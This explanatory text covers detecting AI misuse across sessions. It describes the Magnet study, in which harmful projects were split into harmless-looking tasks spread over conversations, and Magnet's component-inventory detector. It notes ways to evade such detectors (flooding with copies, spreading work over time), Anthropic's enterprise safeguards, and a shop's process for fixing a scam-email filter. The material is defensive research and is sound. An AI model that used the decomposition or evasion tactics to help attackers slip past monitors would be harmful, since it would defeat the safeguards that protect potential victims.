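*Magnet* measured how much attackers gain by spreading their work over several conversations. Its researchers, Natalie Isak and Matthew Dressman, split two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, into harmless-looking tasks. They gave the tasks to nine models in three ways, with 1,080 runs in total. An attack succeeded if it achieved at least half of the items on a checklist:

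| How the attacker delivered the tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 18.7% |
| Over several turns of one conversation | 26% |
| Each in a new conversation | 37.4% |

Spreading the tasks over separate conversations didn't meaningfully increase the attacks' success rate against two of the models. The middle row also shows that about a quarter of the attacks worked within a single conversation.

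The proposed detector tracks what a user has obtained and ignores the stated reason. Experts first list the components that an attack needs. An LLM then reads the assistant's replies in session j and produces a list vⱼ of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each component that the replies supplied. The user's inventory is

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ,

so a component stays in the inventory once any session has supplied it. Suppose phishing needs a fake login form, an email and hosting instructions. If one session gives (1, 0, 0), the next (0, 0, 0) and a third (0, 1, 0), the inventory is (1, 1, 0), or two components out of three. The detector raises an alarm when the share passes a chosen threshold.

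Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, all using the same model:

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

The main gain comes from looking across sessions at all. If half of the scenarios were attacks, as the balanced test set implies, Magnet caught only five more attacks than the 20-message detector. An attacker can flood that detector with copies of one message to push out the rest. With 25 copies, its recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. With fewer copies, the 20-message detector's recall sometimes rose to about 70%, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

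Magnet never removes items from its inventory, so legitimate users can look more suspicious over time. A web developer who builds login pages in March and writes password-reset emails in October will eventually have most of the parts of a phishing kit. Limiting the inventory to the past 30 days would help, but attackers could then avoid detection by spreading their work over a longer period. Magnet covers only attacks that experts have broken down in advance, and the tests assumed that the attacker used one account.

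Looking for misuse across sessions requires stored data, which many companies don't want to leave with an AI provider. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets the customer keep conversation logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. The system entered public beta in November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

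Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers on the design, but its announcement gives no recall, false-positive rate or number of cases found. Sending flags to the customer seems well suited to a bank that wants to know when a thief is using its credentials. It is less reassuring when the customer is misusing the model, because the flags then go to the culprit. Self-assessment traced over 100,000 child-abuse violations to a single API customer. An honest company could have acted on the flags if its own users were to blame, but if the company itself was responsible, the flags would only have warned it. Anthropic doesn't explain in the announcement what it would do when the customer is responsible.

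### What to change after a confirmed case

When the shop's staff look up the customs email, they find that the policy reader returned "no violation". The policy forbids requests for money, card codes and bank details, but this email only asked the woman to ring a number. Staff first have to confirm the scam by asking her what happened on the phone and whether there was a parcel, because an honest grandson could have sent the same email.

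Testers should then update the test record to reflect the case. The old success condition required the email itself to ask for payment, so this scam would have counted as a pass. The new condition also covers emails that use a false pretext to get the recipient to make contact. Testers write a script with the same structure and invented names, and run it on the version that failed. If the scam never gets through, the script has left out something that mattered. They also add a benign twin, such as a message asking an aunt to ring about a birthday party. The shop must rescore the old emails under the new condition before it can compare new results with earlier ones.

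The shop then edits the policy and reruns every script and its harmless twin, because wording that catches this scam may also block the birthday party request. It can also run the new policy over the emails still in its log, which may reveal other victims in time to warn them. To check whether the change catches more than the customs pretext, the shop can test it on a few extra scripts that use different pretexts and that the person editing the policy hasn't seen.

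Finally, the shop could change the feature by using ordinary code to reject phone numbers in gift messages, which already can't contain links. The detector would then no longer have to recognise this version of the scam. Honest customers would lose little, since most recipients already have the sender's number.

When testing before a tool's launch revealed a risk of spam, Anthropic built new detection and an option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. Anthropic later analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related violations and used the findings to update its classifiers and extend its probes.

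Banned accounts include only the misuse that somebody caught, though, so a detector trained on them alone may just get better at finding the kinds of misuse it already detects. A drop in alarms is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that scammers have given up or that they have found wording that evades the detector. The shop needs a source of cases that doesn't depend on the detector. The simplest is reports from recipients, which it can collect by adding a line to every gift message explaining how to report it.
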